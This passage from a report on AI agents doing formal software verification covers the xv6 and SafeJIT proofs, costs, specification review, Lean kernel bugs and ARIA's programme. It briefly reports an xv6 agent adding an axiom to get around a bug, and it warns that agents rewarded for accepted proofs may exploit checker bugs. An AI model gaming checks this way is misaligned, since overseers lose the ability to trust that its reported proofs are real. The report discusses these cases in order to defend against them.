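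Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid less than $3,000 for subscriptions to Claude, Anthropic's model, plus rent for several cloud machines. Subscriptions charge a flat fee, and a company paying by the token for the same work could spend far more.

The agents produced 235.3 million tokens of output and read 174.3 billion tokens of input. Of the input, 171.8 billion came from a cache, because an agent rereads much of the same text at every step and providers charge less for text they have already processed. Prices vary by model, and the project used several, so any conversion into dollars depends on assumptions. At assumed prices of $25 per million output tokens, $5 per million new input tokens and $0.50 per million cached tokens, the bill would be:

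- output: 235.3 million tokens, about $5,900
- new input: 2.5 billion tokens, about $12,500
- cached input: 171.8 billion tokens, about $85,900

The total is about $104,000, at least 35 times the subscription cost. More than 80% of that is for cached input, so a planner should check the price of cached tokens first. Each ten-cent increase per million cached tokens adds about $17,000.

At $135,000 per person-year, the human labour was worth at most about $75,000. With agent subscriptions, labour and agents together cost about $12 per line of kernel, compared with $310 for seL4. At the assumed token prices, the total would be about $27 per line, and the agents would cost more than the people. That is still about 11 times cheaper than seL4, but the saving in money is much smaller than the saving in labour.

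### SafeJIT: a JavaScript engine in 29 days

SafeJIT, which Ebner and a group of agents completed in November 2026, required even less human effort. It is a small JavaScript engine with a just-in-time compiler, which translates frequently used parts of a program into machine code while the program runs. To make that code fast, the compiler predicts the type of data each operation will receive. It adds checks that return control to a slower interpreter if a prediction is wrong, and removes checks that seem redundant. In a web browser, removing a necessary check can let a malicious page corrupt memory.

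This is harder to verify than a fixed program in one respect, because the compiler generates machine code after the proof is finished. Agents therefore wrote a model of the compiler in Lean and proved that the model produces safe code for every program and every guess. They then proved that the real compiler writes exactly the same code as the model.

The theorem states that the engine never crashes on any input, meaning that it never executes an illegal instruction or touches memory that the operating system has not given it. This is much weaker than functional correctness, because an engine that gave wrong answers or exited immediately could still satisfy the theorem. Agents tested the engine's answers separately by comparing them with those of Node.js, a widely used JavaScript system.

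The engine has 6,476 lines of C, including separate compilers for two processor families, and the proofs have about 485,000 lines of Lean. The agents wrote all of it in 29 days under one researcher's direction. Ebner typed 182 prompts, totaling about 17,000 characters, and 68 of them just encouraged the agent to continue. People typed roughly fifty times as much text for the xv6 proof.

A few of Ebner's prompts mattered a great deal. On the fifth day, Ebner noticed that the agent was not using separation logic, and about 28,000 lines of proof had to move to a new foundation. Ebner also asked an agent based on a different model to look for unrealistic assumptions, and it found two within minutes. One was in the model of the computer, which left out the possibility that a processor may keep running old instructions from its cache after a program writes new ones. Correcting the two assumptions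 exposed two bugs in code that the agents had already proved safe.

Ebner contributed at most 0.08 person-years, or 0.012 per thousand lines, about a seventh of the xv6 rate. Part of the difference is due to the weaker property being proved. It also helped that agents designed the engine to be easy to verify, that it runs on a single thread, and that Ebner reused parts of the xv6 framework. A million lines at this rate would take 12 person-years, but that estimate applies to proving that a program never crashes, when agents wrote the program to be verified.

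The proof grew from about 45 lines per line of C in the first complete version to 75 at the end, and it grew fastest when the agents added optimizations to the compiler. Proofs for inference servers may also grow quickly, because optimizations account for much of their code.

### Tests on existing proofs

Other researchers have tested agents and models on statements that people had already proved. They remove the proof, keep the statement, and count how often the system finds a new proof that the checker accepts. This measures proof writing separately from design.

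The early results were poor. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) lists earlier systems for Rocq that proved between 12% and 48% of their test theorems. Most of these systems made the model follow a fixed procedure, such as predicting one proof step at a time. On seL4's theorems, one early study reported success rates of 6% to 8%, and another reached 27% with GPT-4.

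Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, improved on this with AutoReal, a 7-billion-parameter model small enough for an organization to run on its own hardware. They trained it on seL4 proofs, then tested it on 660 other seL4 theorems from all ten proof categories. AutoReal proved 341 of them (52%) with up to 256 attempts per theorem, and 37% with five attempts. In the category that connects the C code to its specification, it proved only 13 of 46.

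Even these figures somewhat overstate what the model could do unaided. Zhang and colleagues gave it the definitions and lemmas used in each theorem's human proof, so it did not have to find them. In a test on 105 of the theorems, the trained model proved 57 with this help and 24 without it. The successful proofs were also short, averaging about two steps. AutoReal is a fair measure of what a small, local model could do in early 2026, but not of what the best agents can do.

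Kan and colleagues tested a much stronger system, Aria, which gives a whole lemma to Claude Code, a general programming agent running Claude Opus 4.7. The agent can search the surrounding files and choose any approach. If Rocq rejects its proof, the agent receives the error and the unproved goal and can try again, up to 30 times. Other checks prevent it from deleting the lemma, changing its statement or marking it as assumed.

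Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris, the library that the xv6 proof uses. It succeeded on the first attempt for 79% of them and never used all its retries. The run took about 380 hours of model time, with no human help after the start. Aria also proved all 217 lemmas from a verification of Rust's standard libraries and all 318 in a library about regular languages. An earlier system had proved barely one in eight of the lemmas in the regular languages library.

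Iris and its proofs are public, so the model may have been trained on them. Kan and colleagues blocked access to the internet and to old versions of the files, and they report that the new proofs differ from the originals except where a lemma is trivial. They also tested Aria on 72 lemmas from an unfinished translation of Iris into Lean, for which no Lean proofs existed. Aria proved all of these too, although Rocq proofs of the same theory were available to learn from. Memorization may have helped, but it probably doesn't explain the whole result.

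A more important limit is that Iris's developers had already chosen the definitions, stated the lemmas and put them in a workable order. Agents did this kind of work badly on xv6. The two results are consistent because strong agents can now write nearly any proof that experts have broken into reasonable steps, but are much less reliable at finding the steps.

Dividing the theory into smaller lemmas also helped. The Lean translation has 72 lemmas where the Rocq version has 49, and Aria proved 90% of the Lean lemmas on the first attempt, compared with 76% of the Rocq ones. Open models can also do part of the work. Kimi K2.6 proved all 40 lemmas in a small comparison, but took about seven times as long as Opus 4.7. It often failed on lemmas with proofs longer than about fifty lines.

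### One person, from application to chip

The broadest project covers several layers of a computer system. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how Hickey directed agents on consumer subscriptions for five weeks. The agents proved a large body of number theory, then built a verified compiler, a small multitasking system and a processor design in seven days. Hickey submitted the processor design for manufacture.

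Each layer has a different degree of assurance. Lean checked the proofs about the compiler and the multitasking system. Together with the application, these have about 16,000 lines of Lean. Automatic solvers checked that different versions of the chip's circuit are equivalent. In the first version Hickey submitted, only 288 of the 902 one-bit storage elements came from designs that Lean had checked, and agents wrote the rest as ordinary hardware code. The manufacturer does not expect to deliver the chip until May 2027.

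Hickey's record of human time is more useful for planning than the chip. Over 4.86 days near the end of the project, the agents produced 28 million output tokens and Hickey was engaged for 37 hours and 21 minutes, or about 7.7 hours a day. This counts presence rather than attention, but it suggests that directing a group of agents can be a full-time job. The agents also worked alone for long periods. In the mathematics project, 43% of changes arrived during stretches of at least an hour without human input, and the longest such stretch that produced any results lasted almost 21 hours.

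Hickey argues that machine-checked proof is no longer an extra cost when agents do the work, because one person can direct so much output only if nobody has to review the proofs. The argument is plausible, but the project does not measure it. Hickey calculated the cost that verification added but withdrew the figure the same day, because another run changed it by a factor of 52. One of the three runs fell in the 10-to-100-times range that the original claim had ruled out. Hickey also notes that the results come from a single expert and do not show what other people or teams would achieve.

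| | xv6 | SafeJIT | Hickey's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6,657 lines of C and assembly, already written | 6,476 lines of C, written by agents | Compiler, multitasking system and processor, written by agents |
| People and time | Two people, 102 days | One person, 29 days | One person, five weeks including the mathematics |
| Written or generated proof | 1.6 million lines of Rocq | 485,000 lines of Lean | About 16,000 lines of Lean, including the programs |
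| Human input | 6,058 prompts | 182 prompts | About 7.7 hours a day when measured |
| Output tokens | 235 million | 71 million | 28 million in 4.86 days |
| Main result | Consistent kernel and legal console output | No crashes on any input | Different assurance for each layer |

### Which limits AI lifts

Donaldson expects AI to ease several limits that have kept formal methods small-scale: the labour of writing proofs, the shortage of good tools, and the difficulty of dividing the work among a team. Donaldson is less confident that AI will help with problems that are intractable for any algorithm.

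There is strong evidence that AI agents can write proofs. Aria completed thousands of lemmas without help, and researchers did not have to write or read most of the proofs for xv6 and SafeJIT.

Agents have also made verification tools easier to build. After finishing the xv6 proof in Rocq, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had an agent translate all of it into Lean. This needed some supervision, but far less than the original work, and the new version is about half as long and takes a fifth of the time to check. Ebner's agents translated a formal model of a second processor family into Lean, which nobody had done before, and worked around ten bugs in the translation tool. A human team might have spent months on either task before it could prove anything about its own program. Agents should also help build the tools that an inference server's GPU code will need.

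Agents can also work in parallel more easily than people, as long as the specifications are stable. For SafeJIT's second processor, one agent wrote the specifications and then assigned groups of functions to others, usually about six at a time. They finished the remaining proofs in three days. The xv6 project kept each function's specification and proof in separate files so that agents wouldn't interfere with each other. But correcting a specification that was too weak could affect many files, and each round of changes for the first console theorem took about an hour. Agents make coordination easier, but projects still need small, stable interfaces.

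Faster proof writing does not make intractable problems tractable, because it does not prevent state explosion in model checking or reduce the number of cases to check in a neural network. An agent can sometimes avoid an exhaustive search by finding a structure that makes most of the cases unnecessary, as a human expert would, but some systems may have no such structure. Intractability matters most for the behaviour of trained networks and much less for kernels and inference servers, because programmers usually have a reason to believe that their code works, and an agent can turn that reason into a proof.

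For conventional software, the computing needed to check proofs may become a practical concern instead. The full xv6 development takes 81 minutes to check on a 24-core machine. If checking time grows in proportion to code, a million lines would take more than eight days on the same machine. Proofs of separate functions can be checked in parallel, so an organization could shorten the wait by renting more machines, but it could not afford to recheck everything after each small change.

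These projects show that one or two experts can direct agents to verify programs of several thousand lines within months, including concurrent code and code not written to be verified. None verified a program as long as 10,000 lines, so an inference server of 100,000 lines is about as large a step as it was for human teams, though each attempt now costs far less. A million lines is still an extrapolation by a factor of 150.

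They also do not show what an ordinary engineering team could do. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had verified systems for years, Ebner works at Microsoft Research and knew the framework well enough to notice when an agent had chosen the wrong logic, and Hickey had built a proof assistant. A team without this experience would no longer need people who can write proofs quickly, but it would still need someone who can tell whether a specification means what it should and recognize when an agent has spent two days on a design that will never work.

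## Checking specifications and keeping proofs current

Even when agents write the proofs, a person has to decide whether the theorem means what it should. Rocq can list every definition that a theorem's statement depends on, so the amount of reading this takes can be measured. Kaashoek and Zeldovich produced this list for the xv6 theorem about console output and found that its statement depends on 630 definitions, totaling 4,627 lines, and on a processor model of about 21,000 lines. Nobody has to read the million or more lines of proof, because Rocq would reject a faulty step. But if a definition is wrong, Rocq could accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

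### What the xv6 theorem rests on

Only 1,591 of the 4,627 lines describe what the console may show. The rest, about two-thirds of the text, describe hardware, with 1,797 lines for the devices, 1,202 for the machine and its shared memory, and 37 for the initial disk. Assuming a careful reader covers 50 lines an hour, the definitions would take about 93 hours to read and the processor model another 420.

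Anyone who relies on the theorem also trusts Rocq's checker, the tool that translates the processor model into Rocq, a Python script that copies the compiled kernel into Rocq, and the command that lists the proof's axioms.

The processor model needs review even though it is the official one, because the proof work exposed a bug in it. A page table maps a program's addresses to physical memory, and each entry records whether the program has used or changed that page. In the model, a core updated this record without checking that the entry was still valid. If one core had just removed a page from a program's memory, another could restore it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the bug when they could not prove one of their invariants, and the model's developers confirmed it.

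A model error can also make a proof easier, so no failed proof reveals it. The first xv6 disk model carried out requests in the order they arrived, but QEMU, a program that imitates a whole computer, sometimes reorders them. The researchers found the mismatch only when they compared the two, and then had to change the model, the disk driver's invariant and the proofs that used it.

### A procedure for reviewing a theorem

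The review should start with a list of the proof's axioms, the statements it uses without proving them, which proof assistants can print. The xv6 proof has three. One is the standard axiom that two functions are equal if they always give the same results, and the processor model needs the other two for certain memory instructions. The project's automated build continuously reports this list, which would expose an agent that added an axiom to get around a bug, as an agent did on xv6.

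But the list would not have exposed the empty theorem about crashes, because the assumption of a fresh disk at every reboot was part of the theorem itself. A reviewer therefore also has to write down the assumptions inside the models, for example that a power failure never leaves a disk sector half written.

The next step is to have someone read the definitions, ideally someone who did not help write them. Reading can find problems that a proof would not. In xv6, the system call `kill` ends the process with a given number. The call `kill(0)` marked an unused slot in the process table as killed, so some future process would die as soon as it started. This broke none of the kernel's invariants. Researchers noticed it because the accurate specification of `kill` looked so strange.

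The models then need testing against real machines. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote 77 short test programs and ran them on QEMU and, where the hardware allowed, on a RISC-V circuit board and a simulation of another processor design. Each test leaves its results in a page of memory, and the researchers tried to prove that the model allows each result they observed. If a machine does something that the model does not allow, the theorem does not cover that machine.

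The tests revealed 35 mismatches. Some were harmless, such as a register that reports a feature xv6 never uses, but others took a lot of work to fix. The original memory model made every write visible to all cores at once, but in QEMU, writes arrived late. Adopting a weaker memory model meant reworking many proofs, and during that work an agent spent two days on failed designs for the disk cache. The circuit board also kept running old instructions after a program had overwritten them, which QEMU never did. At least one mismatch remains, because the official model describes one cache design for page-table entries and other processors may use a different one.

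An emulator alone is not enough for these tests. QEMU starts with a page-table feature switched on, although the RISC-V specification requires it to be off at startup. Developers had tested xv6 only on QEMU, so they had not noticed that the kernel never switched the feature on. An AI company that verifies an inference server would need similar tests for each type of GPU it uses.

The last step is to look for a bad program that satisfies the specification. A kernel that prints nothing satisfies the xv6 theorem, and so might one that lets processes read each other's data. For an inference server whose specification covers only the correctness of its answers, a reviewer could try these:

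- a server that never answers
- a server that gives the right answer after an hour
- a server that answers correctly and also sends every prompt to an outside address
- a server that accepts only the first thousand requests

If a bad program meets the specification, the team has to add a requirement or tell users what the proof leaves out. Agents make this check easy, because a reviewer can ask one to write such a program and prove that it meets the specification. Similarly, when the xv6 researchers were unsure of a specification, they had an agent try to prove it, expecting failure, and learned from the cases where the proof failed.

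### Four questions about a checked proof

Mathematics provides more evidence about mistaken specifications than software does, because AI companies have released far more machine-checked mathematics than people have read. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, sets out four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
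2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the axioms it is supposed to use?
4. Does a second, independent checker accept it?

#### The statement

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right but covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The statement is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake because they could not prove the statement. A statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous because someone can prove it without noticing the mistake.

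In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

Even a correct statement can be hard for experts to check. Axiom, an AI company, has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, compared with 4,627 for the xv6 theorem. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it.

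That reasoning is much weaker for software. Mathematicians already believed the classification was true, and a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false. But nobody knows in advance that a server is correct, and a program can easily satisfy a wrong specification.

People also tend to overstate what they have proved. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small website's check of its own 26 Lean files, using Buzzard's questions. The check found thirteen statements on the site that went beyond what the files prove.

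#### Compilation

Compiling the code is the easiest test in principle, but it can require a powerful computer. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard's machine ran out of memory compiling it. Anthropic then provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. Buzzard also recommends compiling AI-generated code in a sandbox, because the code could delete files.

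A Lean project can compile without errors even though Lean has never checked the proof of its main theorem, because the build may leave out the file that contains it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* advises people to confirm that the build includes this file.

#### Axioms

An axiom that contradicts the others makes everything provable, so one hidden in a large development can invalidate all of it. Comparator, a tool in Lean's package index Reservoir, guards against this. The user supplies a challenge file, a solution file, and a list of permitted axioms. A team can therefore write the statement and leave only the proof to an agent.

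The list of axioms a theorem depends on can change even if its file does not. When Artificial Wasteland moved to the newest version of Lean, eight theorems began to depend on the axiom of choice because the proof of a small fact they used had changed in Lean's library. The theorems meant the same as before, but the site's descriptions of them were now wrong.

#### A second checker

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture states that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number n with 3n + 1. The disproof was wrong, but Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, the part that checks proofs.

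*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, explains the bug. Users can define new types of data, and the kernel rewrites some of these definitions before checking them. In some cases the rewriting dropped an argument, so the kernel never checked it. A nonsensical argument in that position made it possible to prove a contradiction, and therefore any statement. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example three days after Kumar published it, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

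The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Nanoda checks the argument that Lean skipped, but Kumar had used a week-old version with a different bug, and the disproof happened to exploit both bugs. A current version would have rejected it.

Opinions differ on how much a second checker helps. Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. His *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) compares storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. But two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI model specialized in cybersecurity had found more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This is good evidence that independent checkers have different bugs, but it isn't a case in which a second checker stopped a false proof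 that someone had relied on.

An ordinary proof was very unlikely to trigger these bugs, because they required code that sends definitions straight to the kernel and bypasses the usual checks. Agents increase the risk, since one that is rewarded whenever Lean accepts a proof may find this way around the checks. People can also mistake what Lean displays for what the kernel has accepted. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) uses a bug in Lean's text handling, not in the kernel, to make a tiny bogus proof appear with check marks.

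Doubts about Lean concern its programs more than its logic. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) cites a 1997 result that translates a version of this logic into standard set theory with some extra axioms, so the logic is consistent if that set theory is.

Since October 2026, Lean has come with four additional checkers and a command that runs them all. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close human supervision. The proof shows that con-leche's algorithm never accepts a contradiction if the set theory used in the proof is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematics library in about 100 seconds. A translation into Rust guards against bugs in Lean's own compiler.

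De Moura warns that the current method of external checking does not scale to the largest projects, which now have between 13 million and more than 50 million lines. At xv6's ratio of 190 lines of proof per line of code, a 100,000-line inference server would need about 19 million lines of proof in Rocq, or perhaps half that in Lean. Using a second, external checker is therefore practical today for a kernel, borderline for an inference server, and infeasible for a system with a million lines of code.

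### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It released a written proof and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the two differ. One lemma in the written proof bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean proof uses a different argument and reaches a different bound.

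Bastounis and colleagues argue that the paper still needs ordinary peer review because Lean has checked only the version of the proof written in Lean. They do not dispute the theorem, and they take no position on whether the written proof is correct. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly. It describes the Lean code as formalizing the paper's "results", which does not require every intermediate step to match.

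Such differences arise easily, because an agent succeeds as soon as Lean accepts any proof of the theorem. In one test, Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean an incorrect argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors.

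They also argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. This result concerns all possible texts and does not stop people from checking a particular translation.

Users of a verified server can mostly ignore this kind of mismatch, because they rely on the final theorem and not on the reasons for it. It matters more if a company gives a regulator a written account of why its system is safe. The account might state that the cache never puts two customers' private data in the same block. Even if Lean accepts the final theorem, that doesn't confirm the statement about the cache unless the statement is also a theorem in the Lean code.

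### When the specification is correct but inadequate

A specification can match its authors' intent exactly and still fail to protect anyone. Verified cryptographic code computes what a published standard defines, but its security also depends on whether attackers can break the standard's algorithm. The security of most widely used cryptographic algorithms rests on unproved assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard.

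On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. A correct implementation of an affected algorithm shares its weakness, even though the proof of functional correctness remains valid. A team that uses verified cryptography should therefore plan to replace the algorithm, the specification and the proof together.

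### Specifications written by AI

Agents can also draft specifications. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes specifications for existing C programs. These are mainly contracts, which state what a function requires from its callers and guarantees in return, and loop invariants. One agent plans what to specify and a second writes the specifications. A verifier checks them against the code, a third agent repairs those that fail, and a fourth looks for specifications that are true but too weak to be useful.

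The repair agent can return to functions it has already handled. This matters because when a caller's proof fails due to a weak contract on the function it calls, changing the caller won't fix the proof.

On 50 programs from 14 real code repositories, 96.8% of SpecAgent's output was correct (precision), and it included 89.0% of what should have been there (recall). In a separate test, SpecAgent completed 604 of 811 verification tasks, while the best existing system completed 523.

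The remaining review is the main work a planner has to account for. If a library's specification should contain 10,000 properties and the same recall applied, about 1,100 would be missing, and nothing would show which ones. These gaps matter most when the customer relies on the contracts themselves. They matter much less inside a system like xv6, where people trust only the final theorem, because a property missing from a contract either makes a later proof fail or turns out not to be needed.

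SpecAgent also derives its specifications from the code, so it can describe what a program does more reliably than what people want it to do. Such a tool might well have specified the strange behaviour of `kill(0)` and proved it. An agent could instead draft the top-level requirements from a design document, but people would still have to check the draft against what they want.

### The cost of change

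In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published a critique of formal verification that Donaldson quotes. They wrote that a "sufficiently fanatical researcher" might spend two or three years verifying a program that was certain to stay the same, but that real programs keep changing. They saw no reason to expect a modified program to be easier to verify than the original.

seL4's record partly supports them. After the first proof, the team added reply capabilities, which let a program answer whoever sent it a message. Re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year. That is far less than the 11 person-years the original kernel-specific proof took, but a lot for one feature.

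Solver instability adds to the work of maintaining proofs. Donaldson cites reports from AWS that verified code in production projects stopped verifying after small, seemingly unrelated edits. AWS considers this one of the factors that held back Dafny's adoption.

xv6 has the best record of maintenance by agents. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proof to a new version of the kernel's source code 26 times in 102 days. Because the theorem is about the compiled kernel, even a small edit can move code and data to new addresses and affect proofs throughout the project. The median update changed 2,822 lines of written specification and proof.

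For the 25 updates with surviving records, the median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two human prompts. The fastest took two minutes, and the slowest took 12.2 hours because most of the kernel's addresses moved and a new check in the source code changed a specification. The 25 updates took 39.5 hours in total, or 1.8% of the project's agent time. At the token prices assumed earlier, each update cost about $75 on average.

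Given these figures, much of the 1979 objection no longer applies to small changes. The figures can't be fairly compared with seL4's person-year, because many of the xv6 updates were bug fixes and none is known to have added a feature of similar difficulty. They also leave out the move to a weaker memory model, which was probably the most disruptive change. The researchers found that agents write new specifications and proofs with little supervision but need careful direction to revise old ones.

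### Software that changes every day

Daily updates are feasible for a system of xv6's size. A typical repair takes 35 minutes and a full check of the Rocq proofs takes 81, so a new version could be ready in about two hours. Even with the slowest repair, it would be ready within 14 hours.

Checking time becomes a problem as the system grows. If checking time grows in proportion to the code, the proofs for a 100,000-line inference server would take about 20 hours to check on the same machine. At the Lean version's speed they would take about four hours, and less with more machines. Listing the axioms takes 17 of the 81 minutes, and a team could do that once a night instead of after every change.

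Repairs may grow in the same way. If so, the median update to an inference server would need almost nine hours of agent time for repairs, and daily updates would cost roughly $280,000 over 250 working days. A proof about source code would probably need fewer repairs, because moving a function to a new address would not affect it, but the team would have to trust or verify the compiler.

Only some changes to an AI company's software affect the proof, and some of the most frequent changes may require no new proof work. The table lists the main kinds of change.

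| Change | Work for the team | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New weights for the same model design | None, if the proof holds for any weights | No verified server exists yet |
| Faster code with the same specification | Repair and recheck the proofs | xv6: median of 35 minutes for all source updates |
| New feature or changed requirement | Review the new specification, then repair every proof that depends on it | xv6: 12.2 hours for one added check; seL4: about a person-year for one feature |
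| Corrected hardware model | Test the model again and repair the proofs | xv6: 0.8, 1.7 and 10.9 hours for three updates |
| New type of GPU | Write or obtain a model, test it, and adapt the proofs | No record |
| New version of the proof assistant | Recheck everything and repair what breaks | Artificial Wasteland: 2 of 26 files broke |

A company that changes its server several times a day could release a verified version once a day or once a week and run newer code only where mistakes are tolerable. The verified version would always be slightly out of date. This works less well for urgent security fixes, which the company may have to deploy before it repairs the proof.

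### Costs of code and costs of requirements

Some of these costs grow with the amount of code. They include writing and repairing the proofs, checking them, and running a second checker. Agents and computers do most of this work, so it should become cheaper as they improve.

How much people must review depends mainly on the requirements and the hardware. The xv6 project also has a theorem that the file system stays consistent. Its conclusion is 994 lines long, compared with 1,591 for the console theorem, and the two share about 3,000 lines of definitions for the machine and devices. Each new requirement of this kind therefore adds about a thousand lines to read, even if the kernel stays the same. A kernel ten times as large would add almost nothing to the reading if it ran on the same hardware and met the same requirements.

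The number of requirements is only a rough guide to the effort of checking a specification, because some requirements are much harder to state than others. "No customer can learn anything about another customer's prompts" is one sentence in English, but a formal version that covers leaks through response times would need a timing model of caching, batching and the GPU. Reviewers would have to test that model on every type of GPU in use. This one requirement could easily need more expert attention than the rest of an inference server's specification.

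## Planning the budget, staff and schedule of a programme

A programme's managers have to recruit people, choose targets, build shared tools and persuade someone to use the results, as well as verify individual systems. Two published plans are old enough to compare with what happened: a roadmap that David Dalrymple drew up in 2023, and the plan for Safeguarded AI, the British programme that Dalrymple then directed.

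### Dalrymple's roadmap

Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, describe the roadmap in a post that Dalrymple proofread. The goal was to build the architecture that Dalrymple had proposed in 2022, with language models close to human ability writing the world model and people checking it line by line. The fastest version of the roadmap had four stages:

1. Third quarter of 2023: small research projects, such as a toy world model of the game Super Mario and a language model trained to guide a model checker.
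2. Fourth quarter of 2023: first projects inside AI companies.
3. Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028: a formal arrangement in which the companies jointly increase their investment. Dalrymple considered this the critical stage.
4. By 2029: an international consortium to build the system, with talks starting in 2024.

Dalrymple joined ARIA before completing the first two stages. In a review about two years after the post, a co-author judged the coalition-building on track and the technical work behind. Nobody had published the toy Super Mario model. One researcher had spent half a year studying infra-Bayesianism, the theory of worst-case uncertainty that the model was supposed to use, and could not work out what such a model would be. The reviewer's main reason for not recommending such plans to policymakers was the complete lack of prototypes.

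The AI companies have not yet made the joint arrangement, though the 2028 deadline is still ahead. The roadmap's main weakness as a plan is that it gives dates but no staffing or budget for any stage, and does not specify a result that would end the project. As a result, nobody had agreed to act on warning signs such as the missing prototype.

### The comparison with the Large Hadron Collider

Dalrymple agreed that the world model would be one of the largest science projects in history, but expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, approved the collider in 1994 and first ran beams through it in 2008. The collider's budget was about €7.5 billion ($9 billion), and more than 10,000 scientists and engineers took part.

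That is a generous upper limit. Dalrymple's plan involves going through about 2 million scientific papers. If a person spent one hour on each, the reading would take 1,250 person-years and cost about $170 million at the $135,000 per person-year used earlier.

One reader of the post objected to another part of the comparison, asking whether the plan required verifying all the software and hardware on the computers involved, which might be expensive enough to refute the cost claim. At seL4's rate, verifying Linux alone would have cost about $10 billion, more than the collider. At the $27 per line estimated for xv6 with agents, it would cost about $0.9 billion if the cost stayed proportional to size, so AI has weakened this objection considerably.

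Another objection, about the computing a detailed world model would need, still stands. Kolly and Segerie write that the model needs nothing below the level of quantum chemistry. A commenter with years of experience in simulating quantum chemistry replied that a cube of material one nanometre across can take days to simulate on hundreds of processor cores. Defenders answered that the world model could be coarse and cautious instead, which would take less computing but bring the loss of usefulness described earlier.

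A third commenter guessed, without giving a calculation, that the simulation would take closer to 60 years than 6. The guess is weak evidence, but it shows how widely informed readers disagreed. The collider's builders knew what beam energy they needed and could estimate the cost of the magnets to reach it. Nobody yet knows how much detail a world model needs, so there is little basis for the claim that it would cost less than the collider.

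### Safeguarded AI: the plan and the outcome

ARIA's programme has £59 million, roughly a hundredth of the collider's budget. It began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

The original plan depended on a machine-learning phase. ARIA (2025) set aside £1 million for up to five teams to prepare full proposals, after which one non-profit organization would receive £18 million. Applications for the £18 million grant closed on 1 October 2025, and ARIA dropped the phase the following month without choosing a winner.

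Dalrymple explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable, because general-purpose models would probably gain many of the same capabilities anyway. Dalrymple had already concluded that ARIA would probably reject every applicant, and a colleague suggested stopping immediately.

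Cancelling the phase was good programme management. ARIA had split it in two, so the cancellation wasted at most the £1 million for proposals, some staff time and the applicants' effort. ARIA redirected the £18 million to tools. A planner should be similarly reluctant to pay for general proof-writing ability, which AI companies are improving at their own expense.

ARIA later cancelled a second round of grants for applications such as energy networks and clinical trials. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. The table compares the original plan with the programme's position in late 2026.

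| Part | Original plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | One dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs | 22 projects; 7 had closed and 15 were active in August |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit | ARIA dropped it and moved the money to tools |
| Physical applications | Two rounds of grants | First-round projects continue; ARIA cancelled the second round |
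| Cybersecurity | No separate phase | £20 million call in May 2026; eight projects |

The programme's output so far is mostly preparatory. For example, ARIA reports that a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. This work helps decide what to specify, but the programme's public pages do not yet list a finished verified component.

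The programme will also be hard to judge when it ends, because almost any respectable demonstration could count as success. The May 2026 thesis defines success in the narrow sense as "credible proof points" on consequential systems and a toolkit that makes them possible. ARIA wants applications that could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year once mature, but it sets no minimum size for a verified system and no maximum cost.

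### The cybersecurity call

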